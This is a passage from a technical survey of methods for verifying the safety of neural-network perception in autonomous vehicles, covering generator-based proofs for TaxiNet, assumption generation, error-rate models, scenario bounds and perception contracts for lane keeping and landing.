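The size of the network still mattered. Katz, Corso and colleagues reduced the images from 200 by 360 pixels in colour to 8 by 16 in greyscale, or 128 numbers each. They also replaced their original generator with a simpler network trained to imitate it, which had four hidden layers of 256 units. The grid covers positions up to 11 metres from the centreline and headings up to 30 degrees from it. Each range is divided into 128 segments, giving 16,384 cells of about 17 centimetres by half a degree.

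They proved that, for images from the generator, the controller keeps the aircraft on the runway and steers it towards the centre. When Cai and colleagues ran this method from all starting states within 10 metres and 10 degrees of the centreline, the set of reachable cells shrank and stopped changing after 22 seconds, at 661 cells, or 4% of the grid. Because the set stopped changing, the result has no time limit, as in the VerticalCAS proof. It also allows the latent variables to change at every step, so the simulated conditions can vary during a run.

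### Tighter bounds and larger images

The 2021 method overestimates the reachable set in the same two ways as the VerticalCAS proof. It pairs every steering angle possible in a cell with every state in that cell, and it rounds the result up to whole cells after each step.

Cai and colleagues reduced the first error by analysing the network and the equations of motion together, which preserves the link between each state and its command. They reduced the second by chaining two steps of the loop into one larger network, so the method rounds to cells less often. The verifier α,β-CROWN failed on the combined problem because its initial bounds on the steering angle were so loose that they extended past 90 degrees, where the tangent is infinite. Cai and colleagues switched to an exact analysis of the network and enclosed the equations of motion between linear bounds.

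| Method | Cells reachable from a single cell after two steps | Cells in the settled set | Computing time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 method | 55 | 661 | not reported |
| Combined analysis, one step at a time | 40 | 383 | 51 hours |
| Combined analysis, two steps at a time | 25 | 240 | 3,955 hours |

The last method takes 77 times as long as the one before it, which is more than five months on a single machine. The extra precision is needed when there is less margin. With cells twice as wide and twice as high, only the two-step method could prove that the aircraft stays on the runway.

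They also verified an emergency braking system that uses larger images, of 32 by 32 pixels. The car approaches a stopped vehicle, and the controller sets the braking force from the image and the car's speed. The grid divides distances up to 60 metres and speeds up to 30 m/s into 100 segments each. In simulations, 3,463 of the 10,000 cells led to a collision, mostly because no controller can stop a fast car that is already very close. The method could not prove any of the remaining cells safe when it analysed one step at a time, even those where the car is 60 metres away and barely moving.

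This happens because the program rounds the car's position out to whole cells. At 0.3 m/s, a car moves 1.5 centimetres in one control step of 0.05 seconds, which is enough to cross from the near edge of its cell into the next one. The program then assumes the car could be anywhere in that next cell, up to 60 centimetres closer to the obstacle. After about 100 steps, or five seconds, the computed set reaches the obstacle. Chaining three steps reduced this error and proved 2,669 cells safe, but 3,868 were still undecided.

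Running the controller less often helped more. When it made 5 decisions per second instead of 20, the number of cells that led to a collision in simulation rose by 4.4%, but the number of undecided cells fell from 3,868 to 348. An engineer who cares about proofs may therefore prefer a controller that performs slightly worse.

A version with colour images and transformer layers took between 2,631 and 3,609 hours. Each image has 3,072 numbers, which is 24 times as many as in the taxiing example but about 1.4% as many as in the original camera image.

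### Images that the generator doesn't produce

These proofs cover only images the generator can produce. If no combination of latent variables produces an image of a wet taxiway reflecting the sun, the proofs do not cover that case. Cai and colleagues acknowledge that safety on generated images does not guarantee safety in the real world. They present the method as a way to go beyond simulation and testing.

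This is a problem of fidelity, one of the four premises of the car's guarantee. It is also a problem of coverage, because the cells cover every position and heading in the grid, but nobody has shown that the latent variables cover every possible appearance of the taxiway.

Katz, Corso and colleagues use a *recall* metric to evaluate how well the generator captures the space of plausible images. Low recall is common in generators trained this way. In *mode collapse*, the generator produces a few convincing kinds of image and never produces the others. Looking at its output doesn't reveal the problem, because each image looks realistic. The test has to take real images and check whether the generator can reproduce them.

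Ma, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Vision-Based Neural Network Controllers with Semi-Probabilistic Safety Guarantees*, state what such a test would have to establish. Write h(s, ω) for the real image in state s and environment ω, and g(s, z) for the generated image in state s with latent variables z. The condition is:

for every s and every ω, there is a z with ‖h(s, ω) − g(s, z)‖ ≤ ε.

Suppose every real image is within a distance ε of some image that the generator produces for the same state, and a proof covers every image within ε of a generated one. Then the proof covers the real image at the first step, so the computed set of next states contains the real next state. The same argument applies at each later step, so the guarantee holds for the real system.

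The proof must therefore hold for arbitrary pixel changes of size ε, which brings back the problem from Boeing's classifier. The verifier is unlikely to succeed if ε is large, but a small ε requires an extremely accurate generator.

Adding latent variables makes the generator more flexible and can reduce ε, but it also enlarges the region to verify. The guarantee is invalid if the generator misses real images, and it becomes harder to prove if the generator adds impossible ones. For example, a generator that could produce every possible image would satisfy the condition with ε = 0. But for an aircraft on the left of the taxiway, it would also produce pictures taken from the right, and no useful controller would pass verification.

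Ma and colleagues checked the condition on test images. For each one, they searched for the latent variables that brought the generated image closest to it, then averaged the squared errors. The average fell quickly as they increased the number of latent variables from 2 to 64. This is encouraging, but the condition applies to the worst image, not the average. If 999 images have an error of 0.001 and one has an error of 0.5, the average is about 0.0015, although the generator has failed completely on one image. No finite test set can rule out worse images elsewhere, especially in conditions missing from the training data. The training data for the taxiing experiment was 20,000 images from the flight simulator X-Plane 11, so even a perfect score would only show that the generator matches the simulator.

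Verification also needs to cover a wide enough range of the latent variables. For the braking system, Cai and colleagues list the generator's four latent variables as draws from a standard normal distribution, but their verification covers only values between −0.01 and 0.01. A single draw falls in that range about 0.8% of the time, and all four do so about four times in a billion. The proof therefore covers hardly any of the visual variety that the generator can produce.

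Ma and colleagues weaken the guarantee in a different respect, by sampling the starting states. They draw N states at random and verify each one for all values of the latent variables over a limited number of steps. If V of them pass, then with confidence 1 − δ the probability that a random starting state is safe is at least

V/N − √(ln(2/δ)/(2N)).

With N = 2,000 and δ = 0.05, the subtracted term is 0.03, so the result can be at most 97% even if every sampled state passes. The result still depends on the condition on the generator. The experiments used grey images of 8 by 16 pixels for taxiing and lane following, and 64 by 64 for a simulated drone. For a model car in a miniature city, the generator was adapted using 400 photographs from a real camera. Using a diffusion model as the generator produced controllers that performed worse and had weaker safety bounds. That comparison doesn't show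 which generator is more faithful, because a generator that leaves out difficult images also makes the controller easier to verify.

### Variations learned or built from photographs

Another approach begins with a photograph and specifies how it may change. Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Learning perturbation sets for robust machine learning*, collect pairs of images in which one is a changed version of the other, such as the same room under different lamps. They train a generator g that takes an image x and latent variables z, and define the permitted variations of x as

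S(x) = { g(z, x) : ‖z‖ ≤ ε }.

Here ε limits the latent variables, not the distance between images. Wong and Kolter test the resulting set of images by checking whether it contains a close match for the real changed image in each pair. This is the condition of Ma and colleagues applied to one pair at a time. Wong and Kolter prove that the mismatch is small if their type of generator is trained well enough. The theorem applies to pairs that meet the training targets, so they measure the mismatch separately on test data. The average mismatch was 0.005 for 12 kinds of image corruption, including fog and blur, and 0.006 for changes in lighting across a thousand scenes.

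Training on these sets made networks more robust. At a medium radius, searches found no corruption that caused an image classifier to fail on 66% of test images, compared with 37% for one trained directly on corrupted images. These figures come from searches for failures, not proofs. To obtain certificates, Wong and Kolter use randomised smoothing, which averages a network's outputs over many random variations and gives a guarantee that holds with high probability.

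For TaxiNet, such a set could describe changes in lighting at places where someone has taken a photograph. But it doesn't relate the image to the aircraft's position, so it can't replace the generator in a closed-loop proof.

Luo and Liu (2026), in *From Decoupled to Coupled*, use a simpler region and concentrate on the output. Their network, which has about 657,000 parameters, finds 23 keypoints on a parked airplane, such as points on its wings, in 64-by-64-pixel colour images. Another program uses the keypoints to work out where the airplane is relative to the camera. The region contains every weighted average of a photograph and up to four altered copies of it, for example with a person or a vehicle pasted in.

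Earlier work verified each keypoint separately, which is stricter than necessary. Suppose the position estimate is good enough whenever the errors of two keypoints, e₁ and e₂, satisfy |e₁ + e₂| ≤ 4 pixels. Guaranteeing this with equal, separate limits requires each error to be within ±2 pixels, which rules out harmless combinations such as 3 and −3. Luo and Liu derive a joint limit on all the keypoints from the permitted error in the airplane's position and orientation, then use a mixed-integer solver to search for a violation.

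With up to four objects pasted in beside the airplane, the joint method certified between 97% and 99.5% of images at the loosest tolerance, compared with 47.5% to 53% for separate limits. At half that tolerance, the joint method still certified at least 98%, and separate limits certified none. Images were harder to certify when the objects covered part of the airplane. With four such objects, the joint method certified 52% of images at the loosest tolerance, although random testing found no failures. The average time per image ranged from about 9 seconds to a little over 4 minutes.

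The certificate covers keypoints, and getting from the keypoints to the airplane's position relies on a linear approximation. The weighted averages are also a poor model of the world. Averaging an image of a person on the left with an image of a person on the right gives two half-transparent people, not one person in the middle, so the region contains images that a camera would never record and leaves out ordinary ones. The brightness changes are real semantic variations, but they are at most 2 steps out of 255.

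### Computing the image from a three-dimensional scene

If engineers have a three-dimensional model of the airport, they can compute the camera image from geometry instead of using a learned model to generate it. Cai and colleagues describe earlier geometric camera models as accurate but not applicable to complex scenes. One such method represents a scene as a mesh of triangles and computes the lowest and highest value of each pixel over a range of camera positions. It allows the camera to move but not to rotate.

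*Abstract Rendering* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2025) extends this to two kinds of photorealistic scene that software can reconstruct from photographs. A *Gaussian splat* scene consists of up to a million coloured, semi-transparent blobs. A *neural radiance field* (NeRF) is a network that gives the colour and density at each point in space. The method computes bounds on every pixel for a range of camera positions and angles, then passes those bounds to a network verifier.

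Blending the blobs is difficult because nearer ones partly hide those behind them, so the software has to sort them by distance. Take two white blobs with opacities 0.8 and 0.5. The pixel's brightness is the front blob's opacity plus the part of the rear blob's opacity that shows through. This is 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.9 in one order and 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.9 in the other. But if a verifier can't determine the order and bounds each position separately, the front and rear opacities can each range from 0.5 to 0.8. The computed brightness then ranges from 0.6 to 1.2, although brightness can't exceed 1. Ji and colleagues avoid sorting by comparing each pair of blobs to determine which is in front. This gives the same image but much tighter bounds.

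In one experiment, a virtual camera circles an object while a standard classifier labels it. They divided the circle into small intervals and tried to certify the correct label for each:

| Object and scene type | Intervals | Correct in all samples | Certified | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airplane, Gaussian splats | 62,832 | 96.0% | 74.5% | 19 hours |
| Car, Gaussian splats | 62,832 | 96.3% | 76.7% | 15 hours |
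| Truck, Gaussian splats | 62,832 | 71.8% | 31.9% | 16 hours |
| Car, NeRF | 3,142 | 75.9% | 42.1% | 2 hours |

The camera is 40 metres from the airplane, so each interval corresponds to about 4 millimetres of camera movement. Only the angle around the circle changes. A taxiing aircraft changes both position and heading, so a grid this fine would require far more intervals. The results for position estimates are weaker. Along a 6-metre line of camera positions, verification certified an error below 20% for 23.3% of the intervals, while sampling found no failure in 52.4%.

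Part of the gap arises because the method bounds each pixel independently, so the resulting set includes images in which every pixel comes from a slightly different viewpoint. The certificates also cover only open-loop properties, and Ji and colleagues leave verifying networks that control a vehicle to future work.

The scene model replaces the generator used for TaxiNet, and the guarantee assumes that it matches reality. Engineers can at least check the match directly by photographing the airport from a measured position and comparing the photograph with the computed image. *QuantileGS* (2026) applies conformal prediction to the colour errors of Gaussian splat scenes. This statistical method uses a sample of measured errors to compute a bound that holds for a chosen share of new cases, as long as they resemble the sample. However, Ma and colleagues' condition requires a bound for every image,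 and errors measured on a dry afternoon are a poor guide to errors on the same taxiway under snow.

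## Generating the assumptions that a taxiing aircraft needs from its perception

The controller and the aircraft are easier to model than what the camera records. An engineer can therefore leave out the camera and the network, analyse the controller and aircraft models, and compute which perception errors they tolerate.

In 2018, Păsăreanu and colleagues still worked forwards from the network. They proposed passing the certified regions of the braking car's network to a model checker, a program that searches all the states of a system model for a violation. Because some mistakes matter less than others, such as labelling a green light yellow, they also allowed a weaker certificate that rules out only one particular wrong label in a region. They later wrote that they had left open how these certificates relate to the safety of the whole car. They took up that problem in 2023, in *Assumption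 Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems*, using the taxiing system built around TaxiNet.

### The system without its network

The model consists of four *labelled transition systems*, each a finite set of states with named actions that lead from one state to another. The sensor turns the aircraft's true state into an image, the perception network turns the image into an estimate of the state, the controller turns the estimate into a command, and the dynamics turn the command into a new true state. The controller and dynamics form M₁, the conventional part, and the sensor and network form M₂. Only true states and estimates pass between the two parts.

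The aircraft must stay within 8 metres of the centreline and within 35 degrees of its direction. Păsăreanu and colleagues first check M₁ with perfect perception, which would expose faults in the controller itself, and find none. They then let the estimates take any value and compute the *weakest assumption*, a condition on M₂ that holds exactly when the whole system is safe. This condition therefore allows every perception error that the controller and aircraft can tolerate.

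In the smallest version, the taxiway has three strips (left, centre and right), each about 5.3 metres wide, and the aircraft points left, ahead or right. The controller sorts the nine possible estimates into three commands. For example, it turns right if the estimate is "left, pointing left", "left, pointing ahead" or "centre, pointing left". The aircraft starts in the centre, pointing ahead, and the commands have these effects:

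| True state | Go straight | Turn left | Turn right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Centre, ahead | centre, ahead | left, pointing left | right, pointing right |
| Left, pointing left | error | error | left, ahead |
| Left, ahead | left, ahead | error | centre, pointing right |
| Centre, pointing right | right, pointing right | centre, ahead | error |
| Right, pointing right | error | right, ahead | error |
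| Right, ahead | right, ahead | centre, pointing left | error |
| Centre, pointing left | left, pointing left | error | centre, ahead |

The algorithm for the weakest assumption takes this model and does the following:

1. It hides the commands, which M₂ never sees.
2. It moves each error back to the last estimate before it, because that is the last point at which perception could have prevented it.
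3. It merges states that the same sequence of visible actions can lead to. If any of them is an error, the merged state counts as an error.
4. It permits every sequence that M₁ can never produce, since such sequences do no harm.
5. It deletes the error state and all the transitions into it. The sequences that remain are the safe ones.

When the aircraft is on the right and pointing right, only the three estimates that make the controller turn left are safe. Converting this condition back into metres and degrees gives a requirement on the network for a single image. If the aircraft is 2.7 to 8 metres right of the centreline and points 11.66 to 35 degrees to the right, then "centre, pointing right" is an acceptable answer, even though the position may be off by several metres. If the aircraft is in the centre and pointing ahead, any answer is acceptable. A network that meets all these *local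 specifications* also meets the weakest assumption. Păsăreanu and colleagues report that their industrial partner uses these specifications to help work out requirements for the network.

### Checking the assumption, and what the monitor relies on

Păsăreanu and colleagues concede that proving the assumption for the real camera and network is infeasible. Engineers can instead test the local specifications offline on labelled images, or run the assumption as a monitor that stops the aircraft when an estimate violates it. The true state is unknown during operation, so the monitor needs a version of the assumption that depends only on estimates.

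That version turned out to be small. With 101 strips, M₁ has 92,709 states, while the assumption has 301 and took 82 seconds to compute. In all seven versions tested, the assumption has two fewer states than there are combinations of strip and heading. In the three-strip model, the aircraft can never reach two of the nine combinations, "left, pointing right" and "right, pointing left". The assumption therefore has one state for each true state the aircraft can reach.

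The reason is that nothing in M₁ is uncertain. The starting state is known, each estimate determines a command, and each command determines the next true state, so the monitor can calculate the true state by dead reckoning. This is a serious limitation, because in this model an aircraft that ignored its camera and always went straight would stay on the centreline forever. A real aircraft needs the camera because wind, slopes and worn tyres push it off course. When that happens, the monitor's calculated state is wrong and its guarantee no longer applies. If the model included these disturbances, the monitor would have to track every state the aircraft might be in and reject any estimate that is unsafe in one of them, which might mean rejecting almost every estimate. Păsăreanu and colleagues note that, for some systems, no assumption about estimates alone is enough for safety.

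### Error rates in place of the network

The weakest assumption doesn't indicate how often a real network would break it. Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues (2023), in *Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems*, answer that question by replacing the camera and network with a table of error rates. They ran TaxiNet on 11,108 images from their industrial partner and counted how often it confused one state with another. For the heading, the results were:

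| True heading | Images | Read as ahead | Read as left | Read as right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ahead | 7,035 | 67.5% | 30.4% | 2.1% |
| Left | 2,101 | 4.3% | 95.7% | 0% |
| Right | 1,972 | 37.7% | 10.7% | 51.6% |

At each step, the model draws an estimate at random from the row for the true state. This makes the whole system a *Markov chain*, in which the next state depends only on the current state and chance. The model checker PRISM can then compute the probability of leaving the taxiway within a given number of steps. For 30 steps, this took less than 0.1 seconds. The size of the network doesn't affect the time, because the network no longer appears in the model.

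With the error rates listed for the three-strip version, an aircraft in the centre and pointing ahead wrongly turns right 29% of the time, mostly because the network reads its heading as left. It is then on the right and pointing right, where 26% of estimates lead to an error. On the other side, only 3% do. Across both routes, the aircraft has about an 8% chance of leaving the taxiway within two decisions.

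This is also the probability that the monitor stops the aircraft in that time, because the weakest assumption rejects exactly the estimates that lead to an error. Over longer runs the probability of a stop tends towards 1, as it would for almost any imperfect network, though more slowly for a more accurate one. The measure that matters to an operator is therefore the number of minutes of taxiing between stops.

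### A bound for light that changes

TaxiNet's accuracy differs greatly between bright and dark images, which a single table for all 11,108 images does not show. Watson, Alur and colleagues (2025), in *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception*, separated the two groups and found that TaxiNet estimated the heading correctly in 91.25% of the bright images but only 53.87% of the dark ones. In dark images taken with the aircraft on the centreline and pointing straight ahead, TaxiNet estimated that the aircraft was pointing left more often (621 images) than it was correct (499).

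They call a condition that lasts for a fixed number of steps a *scenario*. For each scenario, they compute a summary with two parts: a matrix A, which gives the probability of moving from each starting state to each final state without an error, and a vector b, which gives the probability of an error from each starting state. Two scenarios in a row have the summary

(A₁A₂, b₁ + A₁b₂),

because an error happens either in the first scenario or, after surviving that one, in the second. The expensive computation is therefore needed only once per scenario. For taxiing, with scenarios of 20 steps and at least a 90% chance of starting on the centreline and pointing ahead, the worst-case error probabilities are:

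| Lighting | Probability of error |
|---|---|
| Bright, then bright | 0.030 |
| Bright, then dark | 0.323 |
| Dark, then bright | 0.368 |
| Dark, then dark | 0.551 |
| Drawn afresh at every step | 0.307 |

The last row corresponds to a single table for all images. If about 53% of taxiing happened in the dark, 0.307 would be roughly the right average over many runs. But it would be ten times too high for a bright run and far too low for a dark one.

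Their second case is an F1Tenth car, a small model racing car that estimates its position on a track from 21 laser distance readings. An error means hitting a wall or taking more than 30 steps to complete a segment. From a good start, the error probability was 0.069 for four right turns, 0.338 for four left turns and zero for four straight segments. It was 0.514 for a right turn, two straights and a left turn, which is higher than for four left turns, so the risk must also depend on the car's state when it reaches a turn.

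Often nobody knows the order of the conditions in advance. Watson and colleagues therefore look for a condition φ on the probabilities of the starting states, such that for every scenario:

- if φ holds at the start, the probability of an error is at most ε, and
- if no error occurs, φ holds again at the end.

Then the total error probability over k scenarios, in any order, is at most 1 − (1 − ε)ᵏ. The condition φ is like an invariant, except that it restricts how likely the states are instead of which states are possible.

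Watson and colleagues illustrate this with a scenario that has two ordinary states. The error probability is 0.2 from the first and 0.1 from the second, and φ requires that neither state have a probability above 0.7. They give ε as 0.15, but if the first state has probability 0.7 and the second 0.3, the error probability is 0.7 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.17. With ε corrected to 0.17, φ holds again afterwards, and the bound for two repetitions is 1 − 0.83² ≈ 0.31.

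For taxiing in any mixture of bright and dark, Watson and colleagues found a suitable φ with ε = 0.306. The bound rises to 0.52 over two scenarios and 0.84 over five. The 0.551 in the table doesn't contradict the 0.306, because it allows starts that φ excludes. For the car, ε is 0.74 with all three kinds of segment and 0.13 without left turns. These bounds are too weak to support a safety claim, and Watson and colleagues advise against taking the error probabilities at face value because the models are so abstract. The comparisons are more useful, since they show that an engineer should work on left turns and dark images first.

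### Errors that come in runs

Even within a scenario, the model draws a new estimate at every step, independently of the last. But consecutive camera frames show almost the same scene, so whatever caused one misreading will probably cause another. In the three-strip model, if something on the taxiway makes the network read the heading as left twice in a row, the aircraft first turns right, and then every estimate that includes "pointing left" leads to an error. If such misreadings always lasted for two decisions, the probability of leaving the taxiway would be about 29% instead of 8%.

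Assuming that errors are independent is most misleading when a system fails only after many errors in a row. *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025) describes a car whose tracker loses a stopped vehicle after nine consecutive missed detections, and five more misses lead to a crash. Suppose the detector misses 10% of frames. If the misses are independent, the probability that it misses 14 given consecutive frames is 10⁻¹⁴. If the overall rate is still 10% but each miss has a 90% chance of being followed by another, the probability is 0.1 × 0.9¹³, or about 2.5%.

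The same problem affects a safeguard in the closed-loop study by Păsăreanu and colleagues. A check on the network's internal values rejects 17.9% of images. The system then takes another picture, and gives up after ten rejections in a row. If the images were independent, it would give up about three times in 100 million. But if darkness caused the first rejection, a picture taken a moment later is just as dark. If every retake were rejected whenever the first picture was, the system would give up 17.9% of the time.

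Dividing the data by lighting removes one cause of such runs. Reflections, tyre marks and a dirty lens also cause them, but dividing the data further leaves fewer images for each table. *Control Analysis and Design for Autonomous Vehicles Subject to Imperfect AI-Based Perception* (2025) instead models the detector as switching at random between working and failing, so failures can persist. This model requires the switching rates, which the paper assumes are given, though it states that they may vary with weather, traffic and lighting.

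Errors in position and heading can also be linked within one image, because poor light can affect both. The closed-loop study treats them as independent for simplicity. *Robust Task-Aware State Estimation from Pre-trained Perception* (2026) measured the effect of a similar simplification in a method that outputs a set of possible states. The probability assigned to the set was off by at most 4.4 percentage points, but the set grew to as much as 4.6 times the necessary size.

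The weakest assumption avoids these problems because it covers every possible sequence of estimates, however their errors are correlated. Correlation changes how often the monitor stops the aircraft, but not whether the guarantee holds.

### Cells and sample sizes

All these models divide positions into cells. The VerticalCAS proof treated every cell that the aircraft might enter as reachable, but the taxiing models give each command exactly one outcome per cell. They always move an aircraft at the inner edge of a strip to the same place as one at the outer edge, so they can miss a way off the taxiway. Proving that the model is safe therefore does not prove that the aircraft is safe, even if the error rates are perfect.

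Error rates can also vary within a cell. Cleaveland, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Conservative Perception Models for Probabilistic Verification*, studied this in emergency braking, using a simulated detector whose success depends on distance. By their formula, it detects an obstacle 62% of the time at 30 metres and 38% at 40 metres, so a single rate of 50% for that range is too optimistic at the far end. They replace each rate with a confidence interval to account for the limited number of samples, then widen it by an estimate of how much the rate changes across the cell. With the widened intervals, the computed range contained the true probability of safety at every cell size they tried, while with confidence intervals alone it did so only for very small cells. The widening relies on a fitted curve, however, and the guarantee depends on that curve not understating the change.

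Smaller cells reduce that variation but leave fewer samples in each, which makes the confidence intervals wider. Cell size also has a large effect on the result. *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy* (Peper, Miao and colleagues, 2025) used intervals for a simulated agent that has to reach a target. Halving the cell width raised the guaranteed probability of success from 0.036 to 0.9998, with no change to the agent.

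An interval doesn't help if the aircraft meets conditions missing from the dataset, because the closed-loop study assumes that the images are independent samples from a fixed distribution. *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety* (2026) illustrates the risk with simulated cars. All 54 scenarios were safe with perfect perception, but 45 ended unsafely with the real perception module. A correction based on recorded data made 33 of those safe. In the other 12, the module's errors went beyond what the designers had assumed from the data.

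Peper and colleagues propose collecting new data before deployment and computing the probability that the old intervals still fit. This probability was between 0.65 and 0.78 in unchanged conditions and zero in ten shifted ones. The test was easy, because they used shifts large enough to cut the agent's success rate from 100% to about 50% or less and left out smaller ones that they couldn't clearly classify. They also report the median over all cells, so up to half the cells could fit worse than that figure, including the ones where a mistake leads to a crash.

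### Where certificates for the network fit in

Neither the weakest assumption nor the error tables require a proof about the network. Certificates can improve the analysis in two ways.

One use of network verification is as a filter during operation. A verifier can check whether all images close to the current one get the same answer, and engineers can then compute separate error rates for the images that pass. Passing doesn't show that the answer is right, since a network can give the same wrong answer for a dark image and every image near it. The filter helps only if answers that pass are more often correct, which has to be measured. *Conformal Safety Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (2025) describes an earlier system, DeepDECS, as combining network verification with this kind of probabilistic model to construct controllers. For TaxiNet, Păsăreanu and colleagues couldn't use standard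 checks, partly because the network outputs numbers instead of labels, so they used rules learned from its internal values. Keeping only the images that passed raised accuracy from 70% to 76% for the heading and from 62% to 66% for the position.

The other use is to prove that certain errors never happen. TaxiNet never classified an aircraft pointing left as pointing right in 2,101 images, but this only shows, with 95% confidence, that the rate of that error is below about 0.14%. A proof would justify setting the rate to zero. It would also make confidence intervals faster to compute. In one comparison, a tool for computing them took 141 seconds when it had to allow for errors that never appeared in the data, and 6 seconds when it could leave them out. Even so, the tool couldn't handle more than four steps of the full taxiing model within two hours.

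Păsăreanu and colleagues suggest such proofs but don't carry any out. A proof would again need a model of the camera's images, such as a generator, and the zero would hold only for the images the model covers.

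## Perception contracts for lane keeping, landing and drone flight

The weakest assumption for the taxiing aircraft depends only on the controller and the aircraft, so a real network may or may not be able to satisfy it. A *perception contract* bounds how far the estimate may be from the true state. The bound has to be tight enough for the controller to stay safe, but it also has to be loose enough for the real network to meet. Sayan Mitra's group at the University of Illinois developed the idea and applied it to cars, a farm robot, a landing aircraft and a racing drone. *How to Guarantee the Safety of Autonomous Vehicles*, in Nautilus, gives the analogy of a speedometer that is never off by more than 5 miles per hour. If that bound is right, a driver who keeps the needle 5 below the limit never speeds.

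### The two conditions

Write o(x, e) for the estimate that the camera and network produce in state x and environment e, where e might describe the light or the fog. Li, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Refining Perception Contracts*, fix a range of environments E and define a contract as a map M, which gives each true state x a set M(x) of allowed estimates. It has to meet two conditions:

- *Conformance*: for every state x that the system can reach and every e in E, the estimate o(x, e) is in M(x).
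- *Sufficiency*, which they call correctness: if the controller receives any estimate from M(x) at every step, the system never leaves a set R of permitted states.

If both hold, the real system is safe by induction, because M allows every real estimate and the sufficiency proof therefore covers every real step. A wider range of light or weather in E usually requires larger sets M(x), which make sufficiency harder to prove.

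### How much error a lane-keeping car can tolerate

Take a lane 4 metres wide, and let y be the car's distance to the left of the centre. At each step, the controller removes half of the offset it believes the car has. If the estimate is ŷ = y + e, where e is now the error, the next position is

y′ = y − ŷ/2 = (y − e)/2.

The car stays in the lane if |y′| ≤ 2, which means |y − e| ≤ 4. If the error can go in either direction, it must satisfy |e| ≤ 4 − |y|. An engineer might instead require that the car never moves further from the centre, so |y′| ≤ |y|. Then |y − e| ≤ 2|y|, and the limit on such an error is |e| ≤ |y|. A compromise is to require |y′| ≤ max(|y|, 0.5), which applies the second rule only when the car is more than half a metre from the centre.

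| Distance from centre (m) | Largest error, staying in the lane (m) | Largest error, never further out (m) | Largest error, compromise (m) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.2 | 3.8 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| 0.5 | 3.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |

All three rules keep the car in the lane, but the first two set opposite limits on the network's error. The first allows less error as the car nears the edge of the lane, while the second allows more. In the exact middle of the lane, the second allows no error, because any correction would move the car away from the centre. No camera can meet that contract, although a car in the middle of its lane is in no danger.

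The direction of the error matters too. At y = 1, the second rule accepts any estimate from 0 to 4 metres, so the network's estimate may be up to 3 metres too far out but only 1 metre too far in.

The simplest version of the first rule doesn't work for a real car, because a car also has a heading. If the car is at the edge of the lane and pointing outwards, it will leave the lane whatever the network outputs, so the invariant has to combine position and heading.

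### Contracts for a lane-detection network

In 2022, Hsieh, Li and colleagues, in *Verifying Controllers with Vision-based Perception Using Safe Approximate Abstractions*, built such contracts for a simulated electric car that uses LaneNet, a published lane-detection network. LaneNet takes colour images of 512 by 256 pixels, far beyond what they considered verifiable. They divided positions up to 1.2 metres from the centre and headings up to 15 degrees into between 40 and 160 cells, and treated each cell as follows:

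1. Fit a linear formula that predicts LaneNet's average estimate from the true position and heading. The prediction becomes the centre of the allowed set, so the contract accounts for any consistent bias in the network.
2. Use an optimisation solver to find the estimate nearest to that centre that would make the controller break the invariant.
3. Set the radius of the allowed set just below that distance.

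Sufficiency then holds by construction, and Hsieh and colleagues confirmed it by running a program-analysis tool on the controller's C code. They tested conformance separately, using at least 300 simulated images per cell and counting how many led to an estimate inside the allowed set. The images showed roads with two, four and six lanes, by day and at dawn. On the finest grid, more than 90% of the estimates in several cells were inside the allowed set.

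They used Hoeffding's inequality to relate this count to the true rate. If a share p̂ of n independent samples conforms, then with probability at least 1 − δ the true rate p satisfies

p ≥ p̂ − √(ln(1/δ)/(2n)).

With n = 300 and δ = 0.1, the subtracted term is 0.062. The bound applies to each cell separately, so the true rate could be below it in about four of 40 cells.

Their first invariant required that a combined error in position and heading never increase. Cells around the centre of the lane scored close to zero, as the second rule in the table suggests. Those low scores disappeared when they replaced the invariant with a fixed limit on the combined error. Cells where the car is near the edge of the lane and pointing outwards still scored badly, and the car is in real danger there.

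In *Perception Contracts for Safety of ML-Enabled Systems* (2023), Astorga, Hsieh and colleagues replaced the round sets with logical formulas, which can describe lopsided sets. A learning program proposes a formula that covers all the safe training examples. A solver then searches for estimates that the formula allows but that break the invariant, and the program uses any it finds to improve the formula. Using 24,144 simulated images, they found a contract for all 40 regions of the lane, covering any speed between 2.5 and 3 m/s.

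In ten of those regions, some training images led LaneNet to break the invariant. The contracts there cover only the safe images, so LaneNet is known not to conform to them. On 800 new simulated drives, the contracts correctly sorted about 99.9% of estimates into safe and unsafe in the other regions, but only 80% to 89% in these ten.

A lane-keeping example shows why checking a contract can be better than watching whether the car stays in its lane. On a three-lane road, LaneNet detected only two lanes, so the car kept its heading when it should have steered right. The invariant still held at low speed, so a test drive would have shown nothing wrong. But the estimate violated the contract because it would break the invariant at a higher speed.

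This study's proof of sufficiency has a small gap. The solver sometimes returned only false counterexamples, caused by rounding and approximate trigonometry. Astorga and colleagues accepted the contract in those cases but acknowledge that this is not a proof.

### Searching for the conditions in which landing is safe

Both lane-keeping studies took the range of environments as given. Li and colleagues' algorithm, DaRePC, instead searches for a range in which a contract exists. They tried it on a simulated aircraft with six state variables, which descends towards a runway along a 3-degree slope, starting 2.3 kilometres away. A network finds known points on the runway in the camera image, and a geometric calculation turns these into an estimate of the aircraft's position and orientation. The aircraft must stay inside a series of boxes that shrink towards the touchdown point. The environment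 has two parameters, the brightness of the ambient light (0.2 to 1.2) and the angle of the sun (−0.1 to 0.6 radians).

The algorithm starts with all of these environments and a set of starting states, and does the following:

1. It samples states and environments and runs the perception software on each. The number of samples comes from Hoeffding's inequality. For a gap of 1% and δ = 0.1%, it is about 34,500, which Li and colleagues rounded up to 40,000.
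2. It fits the centre of M(x) by regression, then fits a radius large enough for the chosen share of samples to fall inside. To claim 90% conformance with a gap of 1%, it needs 91%.
3. It replaces the camera and network with M and computes a set containing every state the aircraft can reach.
4. If this set stays inside the boxes, these starting states pass.
5. If the set is entirely outside the boxes at some time, the algorithm stops and reports a counterexample.
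6. If the set is partly outside, the algorithm splits the starting states in two, removes environments where the estimates are poor, and learns a new contract for those that remain. The removals always keep one nominal environment in which landing is known to work.

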